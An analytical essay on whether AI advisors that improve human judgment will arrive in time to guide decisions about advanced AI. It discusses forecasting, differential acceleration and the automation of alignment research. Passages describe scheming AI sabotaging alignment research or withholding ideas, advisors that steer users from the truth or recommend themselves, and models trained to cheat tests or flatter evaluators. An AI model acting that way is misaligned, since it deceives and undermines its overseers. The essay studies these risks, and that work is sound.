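# Whether AI that improves human judgment will arrive in time to guide the AI transition

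## The question, and what "early enough" means

Andreas Stuhlmüller asked in an October 2025 talk at The Curve, an AI conference, whether AI will make people wise enough fast enough. He is chief executive and co-founder of Elicit, which makes software that helps people find and interpret scientific research. In the written version, Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, he says he does not know, but he thinks many people could help make the answer yes.

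Advanced AI will probably confront governments and companies with decisions that nobody has faced before, and AI may also become the best available source of advice on them. The question is whether that advice will come before the decisions have to be made. If it doesn't, people will decide with roughly the judgment they have now. Lukas Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, thinks it unclear which will come first by default. He raises the point while discussing the argument that nobody needs to work on the hardest questions about advanced AI today because AI will help to solve them later. That argument works only if AI can help before the problems arise.

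The *AI transition* is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most intellectual work, including research on AI itself. Much of the urgency comes from AI taking over that research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI that could replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or months. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and researchers disagree about whether it would last weeks or decades. The fast versions usually involve a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI algorithms and the improved AI repeats the process, without needing more hardware.

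### Wisdom and AI advisors

Wisdom here means good strategic and moral judgment: seeing which questions matter, weighing them well and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. The psychology of wisdom helps tighten this loose definition. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) argues that wisdom serves to handle intractable problems, the ones that calculation cannot settle. This is why nobody calls a person wise for solving a tricky integral. A problem can be intractable because the values in conflict share no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, the underlying process keeps changing, or the situation lies far outside anyone's experience. Decisions about advanced AI plausibly have all of these features.

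On this account, wise people use strategies at two levels. Lower-level strategies address the problem itself and include rules of thumb, stories about cause and effect, and formal methods. These often conflict ("look before you leap" against "he who hesitates is lost"), so people also need higher-level strategies for managing them, which Johnson and colleagues call metacognition. One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. Her medical knowledge belongs to the lower level, while her wisdom lies in noticing the limits of that knowledge, looking for someone who knows what she doesn't, checking whether his experience fits this unusual patient, and then deferring to him. Another example is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has already lost and works out what might have caused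 the loss.

Some people doubt that we should want wise machines. Oscar Delaney argued in a 2024 essay that wisdom is more intuitive than carefully reasoned, which makes its conclusions easy to pass on but hard to justify, and that early advanced AI should instead give reasons a human can check. This is a fair objection to an AI that gives answers without explaining them. It has less force against the account above, on which wisdom consists largely of checking one's own reasoning, because much of that checking could be done where people can see it. Still, the objection points to a real danger in calling an AI "wise", and advice that decision-makers cannot examine should probably not count as wise in the sense that matters here.

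An *AI advisor* is an AI system that a person or institution uses to improve its judgment about what to believe or do. Stuhlmüller gives the example of a system that is asked what would happen if California tried to secede from the United States. It proposes several precise versions of the question, checks them with the user, and lays out forecasts along different branches that the user can inspect. He also describes a label beside each person on a social network showing how reliable that person's past claims have been, and a mediator that talks to every member of a group in parallel and looks for a decision they can all accept. He thinks developers could build many such tools with present AI.

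None of these advisors needs to be wise itself, because what counts is the judgment that the person and the machine reach together. A good forecasting tool might be unable to assess what matters and still save a wise user from a bad mistake. Even a system that reasons very well doesn't help people who ignore it.

### Four decisions

Talk of "guiding the AI transition" is vague until one says which choices need guidance. Four come up repeatedly.

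Companies and governments decide how fast AI should develop whenever they fund, train, release or hold back a system. Finnveden wants AI to advise on how nations could coordinate an intelligence explosion. This problem is as much strategic as technical, because each party's best pace depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

The main worry in deciding when to hand AI research to AI is *misalignment*, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Finnveden expects any AI takeover to happen mostly through error, since almost nobody in power wants one. He says his probability of a takeover would more than halve if people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This is one person's estimate and he offers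 no calculation for it, but it shows why someone might care so much about advice that improves people's beliefs.

AI advisors can help with the problem of who controls the power AI creates, but they are also part of it. Finnveden wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get access to these advisors at about the same time, so that each can check the others. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), warn that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power at everyone else's expense.

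People could err in either direction when deciding how to treat digital minds, AI systems that may have experiences or interests of moral importance. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from April 2026, gives the examples of humanity handing over the universe to digital minds that are not conscious, and of humanity failing to give conscious ones the dignity they deserve. A society with excellent forecasts could still make either mistake, because the dispute is partly about what consciousness is and how conscious beings should be treated.

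### The timing condition

For any one decision, three quantities determine whether an AI advisor comes in time. Let *A* be the date on which an advisor good enough for that decision first exists. Let *L* be the adoption lag: the time that the relevant decision-makers then need to get hold of the advisor, come to trust it and heed it. Let *D* be the date on which they make the decision, or on which events take it out of their hands. The advisor is early enough only if

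*A* + *L* ≤ *D*.

The stretch from *A* to *D* is the *window*, so the condition asks whether the lag fits inside the window.

Suppose a tool that can give sound advice on handing research to AI appears in January, but the leaders of an AI company need until September to test it and learn to rely on it. If they hand over the research in June, the advice comes three months too late, even though the tool itself appeared five months early.

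All three terms are harder to pin down than the formula suggests. *A* depends on what "good enough" means, and people may not recognise the date when it comes. Johnson and colleagues think that tests made in advance can only partly evaluate wisdom, and they conclude that wise AI should be introduced slowly. If they are right, some of *L* is time well spent, because a minister who follows an AI advisor on the day of its release has no good reason to trust it.

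Following the advice of an advisor before *A* may be worse than having no advisor. Forethought's 2026 article names two ways this could happen. In *epistemic misalignment*, a tool steers its users away from the truth in ways they cannot detect. In *trust lock-in*, early trust in a tool sustains itself even though the tool does not deserve it, for instance because the tool keeps recommending itself over its rivals. Either would look like successful adoption to someone who only counted users.

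Preparation before *A* can shorten the lag, however. Institutions can practise on weaker tools, and a tool's makers can build a track record before the important decision comes up. Finnveden adds a political reason to begin early. People on both sides of a controversy may agree to give weight to an AI-based method while nobody knows which side it will favour, but that agreement gets much harder to reach once its results have gone against one side. Stuhlmüller suspects that adoption is the most important thing to work on.

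As for *D*, the chance to make a decision can pass before anyone makes it. For example, a company's engineers could delegate a little more AI research to AI each month until they can no longer follow the work, without the board ever voting on it. Stuhlmüller guesses that the period of greatest risk and opportunity, from when AI speeds up AI research until superintelligence, might last 6 to 12 months, but *D* for a given choice could fall well before that period ends.

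The same AI advisor can therefore be early enough for one decision and too late for another. Advice on the pace of development rests partly on forecasts, which can be scored against *ground truth*, an independent answer. Developers can therefore see whether a forecasting tool works and improve it. They have no such answer for questions about the moral status of digital minds, so *A* may fall much later there. *L* varies too. A company that builds the leading models can give its executives an advisor at once, while a legislature may have to wait for access and then debate whether to believe it. The company might therefore get good advice in time for decisions about its own research, even if the legislature doesn't get it in time for decisions about the company.

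The decisions also affect one another. Choosing to develop AI more slowly pushes back *D* for the other three, and choosing to race brings it forward. This makes the decision about pace especially important, but it is also among the first to come up, when advisors are at their weakest.

### Understanding, building and differential acceleration

A general speed-up in AI would do little to help meet the timing condition. It would bring *A* forward, since better models make better advisors, but also *D*, since the same models create the problems. Whether the condition is met depends on which abilities improve faster than others.

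Finnveden divides the relevant abilities into two groups. *Understanding work* covers forecasting, strategy, policy and philosophy. *Building work* covers coding, AI research and other technology, such as biological research and robotics. He suspects, but isn't confident, that it would be good for understanding to advance ahead of building, because new technologies bring accidents and misuse that better understanding might prevent. He also thinks people could advance one group separately from the other, partly because the two differ in how quickly the world corrects mistakes. The division is rough, and some work, such as forecasting how a new training method will behave, belongs to both groups.

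*Differential acceleration* means speeding up chosen AI applications relative to AI progress as a whole. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small speed-up could matter if it changes whether a dangerous capability or the one that protects against it arrives first. Developers can speed up an application by gathering data on its task or by improving the *scaffolding*, the software around a model that gives it steps, tools, memory or several attempts. Finnveden prefers methods of *elicitation*, which get a trained model to show abilities it already has, because they add less to what a misaligned model could do for its own purposes. All of these methods bring *A* forward, while better interfaces and a trusted brand shorten *L*.

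One could also try to push *D* back by slowing dangerous work. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) favours accelerating helpful tools instead, because this antagonises fewer people and anyone can begin it alone, whereas a slowdown fails if a single capable developer refuses to join. The appendices concede that the market may soon match whatever a well-meaning project has built, but argue that a temporary lead can still be worth having if it falls at a critical moment, which restates the timing condition.

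The idea goes back to *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, a strategy of delaying harmful technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. EA Forum's *Differential progress* recounts that he offered it as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon then extended the strategy to all intellectual progress, so that work on the philosophical and scientific problems of AI safety should outpace work on AI capability. LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress* summarises their version. In 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to thinking itself in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, because he was concerned that people might learn to automate smart actions before wise ones. He ran the competition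 with the research group AI Impacts and offered $25,000 in prizes.

His announcement described wisdom as thinking "which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". It contrasted this with a plan in which each clever step follows well from the last, but which ends up defeating its original purpose. The competition drew 90 entries. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports four top prizes and ten runner-up prizes, including one for Delaney's dissent. Stuhlmüller was one of the judges.

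Some of the top entries came closer than others to proposing something one could build. Rudolf Laine, who won the largest prize, linked wisdom to reusing past experience rather than searching through the options afresh, and argued that such experience counts for less when the world changes quickly. If he is right, inherited good sense may be a less reliable guide during the AI transition. Thane Ruthenis proposed formal definitions of philosophy and wisdom, and Chris Leong compared ways of training wise AI. Gabriel Recchia made the simplest suggestion, to build datasets for skills such as noticing errors and misleading statements.

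Differential acceleration can be hard in practice because a project meant to improve understanding can also speed up the building of AI. In a runner-up entry, Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel identified a form of reasoning that they thought language models need for philosophy. One of the judges, Linh Chi Nguyen, liked the approach but guessed that strengthening this ability would advance dangerous capabilities more than the gain to philosophy could justify.

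### What evidence can bear on the question

Nobody has observed an AI transition, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns only one term of the condition. Arguments about the nature of the two kinds of work give reasons to expect *A* before or after the capabilities that create the problem. Models of AI progress estimate the time available before *D*, but the estimates depend heavily on what the modeller assumes about AI research. Nuclear weapons are a real case in which strategic thought had to catch up with a technology, but they are a single case and the strategists were human.

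Capability tests come closer to measuring *A*, but they work best when answers can be checked, as in forecasting, and some questions in the four decisions have no checkable answer. Controlled experiments can show whether people judge better with an AI advisor, but usually on problems with much lower stakes than these decisions. Measuring *L* requires observing what senior decision-makers do with AI advice, and those observations cover only current tools and habits. Market data indicate whether companies will pay for better judgment without outside help. The record of programmes meant to speed up judgment-improving AI helps show whether deliberate effort can change the order.

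A favourable result on one part of the question cannot make up for ignorance about another. Even if an AI system beat every human forecaster, a president might not listen to it. Being eager to listen would not make the president any safer if the system were wrong about digital minds.

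## Arguments about which comes first, building or understanding

One might expect AI to get good at building before it gets good at understanding, roughly because success at building can be tested sooner. Suppose the board of an AI company asks an AI advisor whether to let AI systems run the company's AI research. The board needs to know how much faster the research would go, which it can find out in a few weeks by running a trial. It also needs to know three things that no short trial will settle: whether the systems would stay aligned while they design their successors, how rival companies and governments would respond, and how large a risk of disaster the gain would justify.

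### Why understanding might lag

Spelled out, the argument for a lag has four premises:

1. AI systems improve fastest at work that supplies plenty of data and quick, reliable feedback.
2. Building supplies more of both than understanding does.
3. Skill at building carries over to understanding only in part.
4. Nobody makes up the difference by training AI for understanding on purpose.

Finnveden's 2024 article for Forethought supports the premise that building supplies more data and feedback. He names four differences between building and understanding. First, building usually gets better feedback from the world. A program runs or crashes, but a foreign policy may take ten years to fail, and nobody sees what the alternative would have done. Second, building is easier to model precisely, and the models help more. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, but nobody has equations that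 good for predicting how a government will react to a rival's breakthrough. Third, building is more modular. A chip designer can improve one component while knowing little about the rest, whereas a strategist has to combine law, economics, technology and the temperaments of particular leaders. Fourth, building is less political. People who disagree about taxes can agree that a battery works, but on policy questions they have to correct for their own biases, as does anyone who grades an AI system's answers.

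Finnveden grants that all four have exceptions. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's news gets feedback much sooner than a new drug does. He drew up the list to support differential acceleration, and he doesn't infer from it that understanding will come second. That conclusion requires a claim about how AI learns.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about the philosophical problems that AI raises, argues that current training methods use data much less efficiently than people do, and compensate by processing far more of it very quickly. AI can therefore become superhuman where data or feedback is plentiful, as in games, mathematics and coding, and still trail people in philosophy and in long-range strategy in the real world. Capability tests can show whether today's models fit this pattern. The argument also gives a reason to expect the pattern to persist, since more computing power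 doesn't create more history to learn from.

If good judgment in data-poor fields requires AI that learns as efficiently as people do, anyone who develops such AI to help understanding catch up with building will probably also make AI more capable at nearly everything, including building. Dai raises this as a question, and there are at least two ways to avoid the problem. Developers could collect feedback on good reasoning about messy questions, or they could put more scaffolding around existing models. Neither requires a new way of learning, though the feedback would be expensive and would have to come from qualified people.

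Feedback is scarcer for forecasts that look further ahead. For forecasts of the next day's news, Finnveden imagines some AI systems writing questions, others answering them, and others checking the answers against the next day's paper. This would produce enough data to train in heuristics that nobody could put into words. For events one to twelve months away, there would be too little data for that, but developers could still test which styles of reasoning led to better forecasts and teach those. Beyond a year, he expects no ground truth to train on, so developers would have to rely on human feedback, guided by what had worked over shorter periods.

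Many of the board's questions fall in that last range. One remedy is *past-casting*, training a model only on data from before some date and asking it to forecast what happened next. Finnveden would like to see models trained without any data from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years. But researchers have found it surprisingly hard to date text from the web, partly because people edit old articles. The longer gaps would also require a lot of artificial text, and the present-day models used to write it would have to keep later information out of it.

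Past-casting also has a limit that the researcher Carl Shulman described in a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast. A system can learn Go from millions of separate games, but the large events of history are few and affect one another. If developers test a model on predicting quantum mechanics from earlier physics and then adjust it towards the right answers, the question of whether anyone will build nuclear weapons becomes less useful as a test. By contrast, Shulman says, the romantic lives of 100 million people are independent enough that AI could become very good at forecasting them over long periods. To learn macroeconomics in the same way, it would need to observe billions of planets with different economies.

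The board's question looks much more like macroeconomics than like romance, because nobody has ever handed AI research over to AI, and the first few cases will probably influence one another. The part about alignment is harder to classify as building or understanding. It is a technical question that engineers can study with models and experiments, but the failure that matters most might happen late, and only once. Dai's argument relies mainly on feedback, and by that measure the alignment part belongs with understanding.

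### Wisdom as stored search

Rudolf Laine's prize-winning account of wisdom gives a different reason for expecting trouble with unfamiliar questions. He distinguishes two ways of finding a good action. In *direct optimisation*, a system searches through the options when the problem comes up. If *x* is the situation, *A* the set of possible actions and *R*(*x*, *y*) an estimate of how well action *y* would turn out, it picks

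*f*(*x*) = the *y* in *A* that makes *R*(*x*, *y*) largest.

In *amortised optimisation*, most of the search has already happened. The system gets an answer by applying a function *g*(*x*; *φ*), whose settings *φ* come from past examples, without going through the options again. A network trained on a large record of good chess games works this way when it simply outputs a move, unlike a chess program that examines thousands of lines of play before each move. The term "amortised" comes from accounting, and it fits because each new answer draws on the earlier search.

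Laine thinks much of what people call wisdom is amortised optimisation, which means reusing the results of earlier search. Often the people who benefit cannot explain it. In Fiji, for example, a taboo against eating shark protected pregnant women from chemicals that raise the risk of birth defects, although nobody knew about the chemicals. Laine describes a wise person as someone who is good at using such results when making something new. He admits that this leaves out a good deal, including choosing the right question and much of ethics.

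This is evidence both for and against a lag. Language models are themselves products of amortised optimisation, since training condenses an enormous record of what people have written and tried. One might therefore expect them to be better at wisdom than at ingenuity. Laine finds this partly true, because programmers already consult them as they would an experienced colleague who knows the established practice. (He was writing in 2024, and developers have since trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, which adds more direct search.) An AI advisor might therefore be good quite early in situations where the present resembles the past.

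The difficulty arises when the world changes quickly, which Laine illustrates with a simple model. Let *I* be the amount of direct search going on in the world and *S* the stock of earlier results that are still relevant. If search grows exponentially at rate *g* and old results lose their relevance at rate *k*, the ratio *S*/*I* settles at 1/(*g* + *k*). With both rates at 5 per cent a year, the stock equals ten years of search at the current pace. If *g* rises to 100 per cent a year, it equals slightly less than one year. The rates are only illustrative, but in the model experience counts for less during rapid growth without ever becoming worthless. Laine expects even a society transformed by AI to keep relying on its accumulated knowledge. He warns that the model is less useful just after a very fast takeoff, which is close to when the board would be deciding. A fast takeoff would probably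 also raise *k*, because old results would lose their relevance sooner.

An advisor could usefully tell the board how organisations have lost track of work they delegated, but could not point to a case in which the delegate redesigned itself every few months. In place of precedent, Laine suggested either finding principles general enough to cover AI as a special case or simulating how the people and systems involved would behave. He expected both to be hard for AI to automate fully, although even the models of 2024 could make scenario exercises cheaper by playing the different actors.

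He also cites the Kennedy administration as an example of gaining wisdom from failure. After the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, it improved its intelligence analysis and brought in more varied opinions, and it handled the Cuban Missile Crisis better the following year. But a board that hands over its research and cannot take it back may not get another chance to apply what it learned.

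### Why there might be no lag

If skill at building carries over well to understanding, a shortage of direct feedback on strategy matters much less. Shulman's view is close to this. When Rob Wiblin asked him in an interview what sort of business would fund AI meant to improve judgment, Shulman replied that Wiblin was probably imagining such AI as more distinct from other AI than it is. A system that writes software has to predict whether the program will work for its users and how often it will crash. Nearly every useful job involves predicting the results of one's own actions, so making AI more capable in general also develops a very large part of what makes a good advisor.

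But Shulman made an exception for long-term forecasts, and for questions whose answers a model has already seen in training. He said developers have to set things up differently for those, and there is less independent data to learn from. So he thinks wise advisors will come mostly from scale rather than dedicated projects, with extra work for large and distant questions. He didn't doubt that an advanced society could eventually have excellent forecasting and science, but he wondered how far along the tools would be when people wanted them for the early decisions about AI.

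His argument, applied to the board, is convincing about speed. An AI system that runs experiments all day will learn to predict which ones succeed, and this is most of what one needs to estimate how fast automated research would go. The argument is less convincing about whether a successor system would deceive its overseers a year later, because that prediction is very different from anything the system has practised. People who expect a lag and people who don't probably disagree mainly about whether general intelligence can make up for that lack of practice.

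Shulman proposes a method for questions that have no ground truth, such as those in philosophy. Researchers would look for rules of reasoning that make AI systems more accurate where the answers are known, and keep the rules few and simple so that nobody could hide the desired answers inside them. They would then train an AI system to lie while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until it could no longer do so. They would apply the rules to the questions without ground truth only after that. One of his candidate rules is to ask how a case would look with the political sides reversed. The board could try this by asking whether it would accept the same risk if a competitor were taking it.

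He is encouraged by Registered Reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. He said that perhaps half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, while those published this way seem to hold up roughly as reported. So a procedural rule can improve conclusions even when nobody knows the right answer in advance. But someone had to repeat the studies to learn that the rule worked, and nobody can run an equivalent check on moral questions. Applying such rules to them assumes that what works for facts also works for values. This may be true, but success on factual questions would not prove it.

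Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and has spent years building software for decision analysis, thinks people underrate AI's potential for strategic thinking. Many of the analysts his circles most trust work from public information, and their advantage is how carefully they go through it. He sees no reason why AI could not do the same. He also disputes that AI improves only where answers are easy to check, since AI systems have got better at parts of coding that automatic tests don't measure. He therefore thinks developers could build capable "AI intellectuals" with existing technology, though the early ones would be mediocre and improve gradually.

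Gooen rightly points out that people tend to compare an AI strategist with an ideal advisor, when the real alternative is the person who would otherwise give the advice. He claims that most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy and owe their positions to many other skills. A system about twice as good as the best human analysts, and safer to take advice from, would be a clear improvement on such executives. But it may still not be good enough for the decision. If no human analyst can tell whether a series of AI successors will stay aligned, an advisor twice as good may not be able to either.

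Other optimists put more weight on what surrounds the model. They think language models already have most of the relevant knowledge, and that simple prompts, followed by more elaborate scaffolding, can do much to turn it into usable wisdom. Their evidence includes the research assistants that AI companies released in early 2025, which search the web at length and write a report. The search company Perplexity released its version within a week or two of OpenAI's, and people who found it nearly as good took this as a sign that well-designed prompts accounted for much of the value. Such reports give a user more context for a decision. But for the board, the arguments about handing over research would be easier to collect than to weigh, and a long, well-sourced report could leave it no better at weighing them.

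Dai, whose point about data supports a lag, has also raised a possibility that would make the lag matter less. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), he suggests that AI systems with enough strategic competence may realise that recursive self-improvement, the process behind a software intelligence explosion, is too dangerous because they are not yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy. They might then persuade people to pause, or help them do it. To recommend waiting, an advisor only needs to recognise that nobody, itself included, knows how to align a superintelligence. That is much easier than working out how to align one, and it is close to the sort of wisdom that Johnson and colleagues describe. So for this decision, *A* might come earlier than one would expect from how hard the underlying problems are.

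Dai's main caveat is that the proposal suits someone who is fairly confident that AI systems near human level will be aligned but worries about what comes after them. If those systems are not aligned, the proposal could backfire, since better strategy would make a hostile system more dangerous. The company that trains the advisor also has a commercial reason to train it not to give such warnings. One commenter on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* expects strategic competence to improve regardless, because it fits where developers are already taking AI. But Dai has written elsewhere that companies will probably work on operational strategy, which an AI agent needs to finish a concrete task, and neglect strategy at the highest level, which includes asking whether the task is worth doing.

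Dai has also suggested that AI might speed up strategy and philosophy much more than science and technology, because philosophers, unlike scientists, apparently don't have to wait for experiments. A thousand copies of an AI philosopher could work through objections without interruption, while a thousand AI researchers would still have to wait for a clinical trial to finish. He isn't sure what follows from this. The suggestion is compatible with his point about data because the two concern different stages. Feedback from the world helps a system acquire an ability, but having to wait for feedback slows the system down once it has the ability. AI might therefore become competent at philosophy late and then progress very fast.

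Speed of this kind would help only if somebody could tell whether the work was making progress. Experiments are slow, but scientists can use them to find their mistakes. Dai himself worries that progress on philosophical problems can be judged only by human judgment, and that AI may find it easier to win approval than to get the answer right. The comparison with science also depends on the field. AI research consists largely of running programs, and many of its experiments take hours or days. Understanding could therefore advance faster than medicine and robotics but more slowly than AI research, and the comparison with AI research is the one that matters for the board.

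### Late, unverified or unelicited

Some of this disagreement arises because "understanding will lag" can mean at least three things. It can mean that when the board has to decide, no AI system can advise it well. It can also mean that a good enough advisor exists by then but nobody can verify that it is good enough, or that a trained model has the ability to advise well but nobody has elicited it.

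Dai's argument about data and Laine's about precedent are reasons to think that the ability itself comes later. Gooen and the proponents of scaffolding agree that decision-makers lack good AI advice today, but they think that all or most of the ability already exists and has yet to be drawn out. Finnveden gives an example of how an ability could stay hidden without anyone intending it. An AI system trained to predict the stock market might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only a series of prices. Likewise, if training had rewarded the board's advisor for agreeable memos, its memos might leave out what it could say about the risks.

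Verification is a separate problem, and better models do not automatically solve it. Delaney's objection to wise AI in *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, that people would have to take its intuitions on faith, applies here too. Shulman imagines an official deciding how to regulate Google or OpenAI who consults ChatGPT and gets a recommendation for rules that favour the company that made it. The recommendation might be sound, but the official would still have good reason to doubt it. The board would be in much the same position if its company's model advised it to hand the research to the company's own models.

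The distinction affects what to do. If the ability comes later, *A* is late, and the remedies are to train models for judgment or to build more slowly. If the ability exists but hasn't been verified, *A* has already passed and the delay is part of *L*, so money would be better spent on tests and track records than on a better model. If the ability exists but nobody has elicited it, a fairly small project might bring *A* forward by months.

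It is hard to tell these situations apart. Suppose the advisor gives the board a bland memo listing considerations on both sides. The model may have nothing better to offer, or its training may have taught it to be bland, which Laine thinks is part of why language models seem less wise than they might. One test is to try better prompts and scaffolding and see whether the memo improves. This works for the question about speed, because the trial will show which memo was right. For the question about how much risk to accept, somebody has to recognise the better memo without an answer to compare it with, so an ability that nobody has elicited can look the same as a missing one.

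The claim about verification needs the fewest assumptions of the three. The claim that the ability itself comes later requires both that feedback is scarce and that skill does not carry over from areas where feedback is plentiful, and Shulman gives good reasons to doubt that this holds everywhere. The claim about verification requires only that nobody has the answers in time, which seems likely for most of the board's questions, however capable the models become. If two advisors disagreed about handing over the research, one could be right and the board might still have no good way to tell which.

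## Arguments about which research to automate first

The board's AI systems cannot work on everything at once, because each copy runs on chips that the company could use for something else. A commenter in an online debate about handing AI development over to AI estimated, with wide error bars, that at handover a company's systems might do 3 million years of human work every year, at about 50 times human speed. If the company gave a fifth of that labour to alignment research, it would get about as much done in two months as 10,000 top experts could in eight years.

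Alignment research, strategy and philosophy compete for the same labour. Alignment research is about how to prevent misalignment, strategy is about what a company or government should do given how others will respond, and philosophy is about what is worth aiming for and whose interests count. The case for automating any one of them first depends partly on whether the others can wait.

### What can wait for better AI

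One argument is that all spare labour should go to alignment, because a misaligned *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than any person) will take over however good our strategy or philosophy is, while an aligned one can solve everything else for us. In their reply to this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand today, for example, achieves little if AI will soon search much faster. They also expect nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences to arrive so late that most of the preparation can wait.

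But some problems arise before superintelligence does. The head of a government or an AI company might use moderately capable AI to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could happen earlier than an AI takeover, because AI can more easily help people who already have power than take power by itself. Nobody else could later use an aligned superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the people who had seized power would control it. The argument for leaving everything to aligned superintelligence overlooks the question of whose wishes it would follow.

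Other problems arise late, but the best chance to deal with them comes early. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and better AI may not shorten the process much. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. They also point out that people may agree to share power only while nobody knows who will have it. A country that thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of winning the race to superintelligence and controlling everything would probably prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources. Its rivals might accept a similar bargain, but once one country has won, it has no reason to make the deal.

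An early agreement can also turn an urgent problem into one that can wait. If nations agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, they can put off deciding who should own the stars until they have superintelligent help. The agreement pushes back *D* in the timing condition. Designing it is work for strategists, and the agreement leaves less philosophy to finish in a hurry.

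### Alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for automating alignment research in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He worries most that fast, plentiful AI labour will make AI more capable while safety work still depends on people, who are slower and fewer. Unless the safety work turns out to be small, or developers hold back a great deal on capabilities, those people will run out of time.

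Carlsmith therefore aims for an *alignment MVP* (minimum viable product), a phrase he adapts from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It means AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. If people could work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an alignment MVP, which is no harder, and it would do the remaining work faster. If they couldn't, they might still be able to build the MVP and then align a superintelligence with its help. People already expect AI companies to reach superintelligence in a similar way, by first automating the research that makes AI more capable.

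On this reasoning, alignment researchers first need a way to get honest work out of AI systems that are about as good at research as the best people, and methods for controlling arbitrarily powerful systems can wait. The plan could still fail if the problem is too hard for any amount of research at that level. Carlsmith thinks people would then have to refrain from building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers.

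To automate a kind of research, people need to be able to tell good work from bad. Otherwise they may train a system to cheat on its tests or tell them what they want to hear, or they may not know what to make of its output. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score has improved, as when a model gets better at predicting text. In normal science they also have to judge which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, but further experiments can correct them. In conceptual research they can only think and argue, and they never see the answer.

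Much alignment research is normal science in this sense. For example, a researcher can run an experiment to test whether a training method makes models less deceptive. But thinking of new ways that AI could go wrong, or writing an overall plan for building superintelligence safely, is largely conceptual. Carlsmith's main examples of conceptual research outside alignment are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, so most of the strategy and philosophy that might compete for AI labour is conceptual too. He thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging such work, because intelligent people disagree about it for so long.

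Carlsmith wants to automate the empirical part of alignment research first and use it to help automate the conceptual part. Automated researchers could run many experiments on *scalable oversight*, which means using AI to help people evaluate AI's work, for instance by splitting a hard judgment into smaller ones. They could also study the behaviour and internal workings of AI systems to learn whether a system that reasons honestly where people can check its reasoning also does so where they can't. Carlsmith admits that scalable oversight may be of limited use. A large team of untrained workers probably couldn't judge a new piece of research in string theory, even if someone broke the task into small parts and AI systems debated the difficult points for them.

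The plan depends heavily on moving from work that people can check to work that they can't. Shulman's proposal to find good rules of reasoning on factual questions and then apply them to moral ones requires the same step. But Carlsmith has an advantage because he may be able to delay it. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP will not require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. If he is right, people could do most of the conceptual work that remains at that stage, and the automated researchers would have better tools by the time they took on the harder questions.

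The plan gets much more dangerous if the AI systems are *scheming*, that is, misleading people on purpose to gain power. Such systems might sabotage the research or hold back their best ideas. Developers could try to detect and prevent scheming, or use systems that have no long-term goals. As a temporary last resort, Carlsmith would consider using research from systems that may be scheming, during what he calls a "sweet spot" in which they can do useful work but can't yet cause a catastrophe. He would trust their empirical research more than their conceptual research, because people can check it without trusting whoever produced it. This is also a strong reason to put alignment before strategy, since people could independently repeat a schemer's experiment, but the board would have no comparable way to check its advice about a treaty.

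*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a January 2026 forecast, concludes that AI will probably make research that improves AI capabilities ten times faster before it does the same for safety research. The forecast compares five areas of each, scoring them from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including the quality of feedback and the company's incentive to automate. The author spent about a week on it and averaged their own scores with ratings from three AI models. The weighted scores averaged 6.45 for capabilities research and 5.21 for safety research. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, while tests for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, higher than one of the capabilities areas.

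These are one person's guesses, and the author warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. The two factors with the largest weights, feedback and the need for computing power, nearly cancel out in the averages. Capabilities research has much better feedback (about 7.5 against 3.4), but extra labour helps it less because it is held back more by a lack of computing power. Most of the gap therefore comes from factors with smaller weights, such as commercial incentives and how much of the work is routine engineering. People can change some of these, which is mildly encouraging. For example, the author suggests that a company could use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to build the next one.

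The scores also support Carlsmith's order within alignment research. The areas closest to engineering scored highest overall, and the most conceptual one scored lowest, even though it got 10 out of 10 for not depending on computing power.

### Strategy

Wei Dai used to concentrate on making AI better at philosophy. He thought aligned AI systems would want to help people align the next generation of AI systems and get through the AI transition, but would by default be too poor at philosophy to do it well. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), he proposed working on their strategic competence as an alternative, because improving their philosophy may be too hard.

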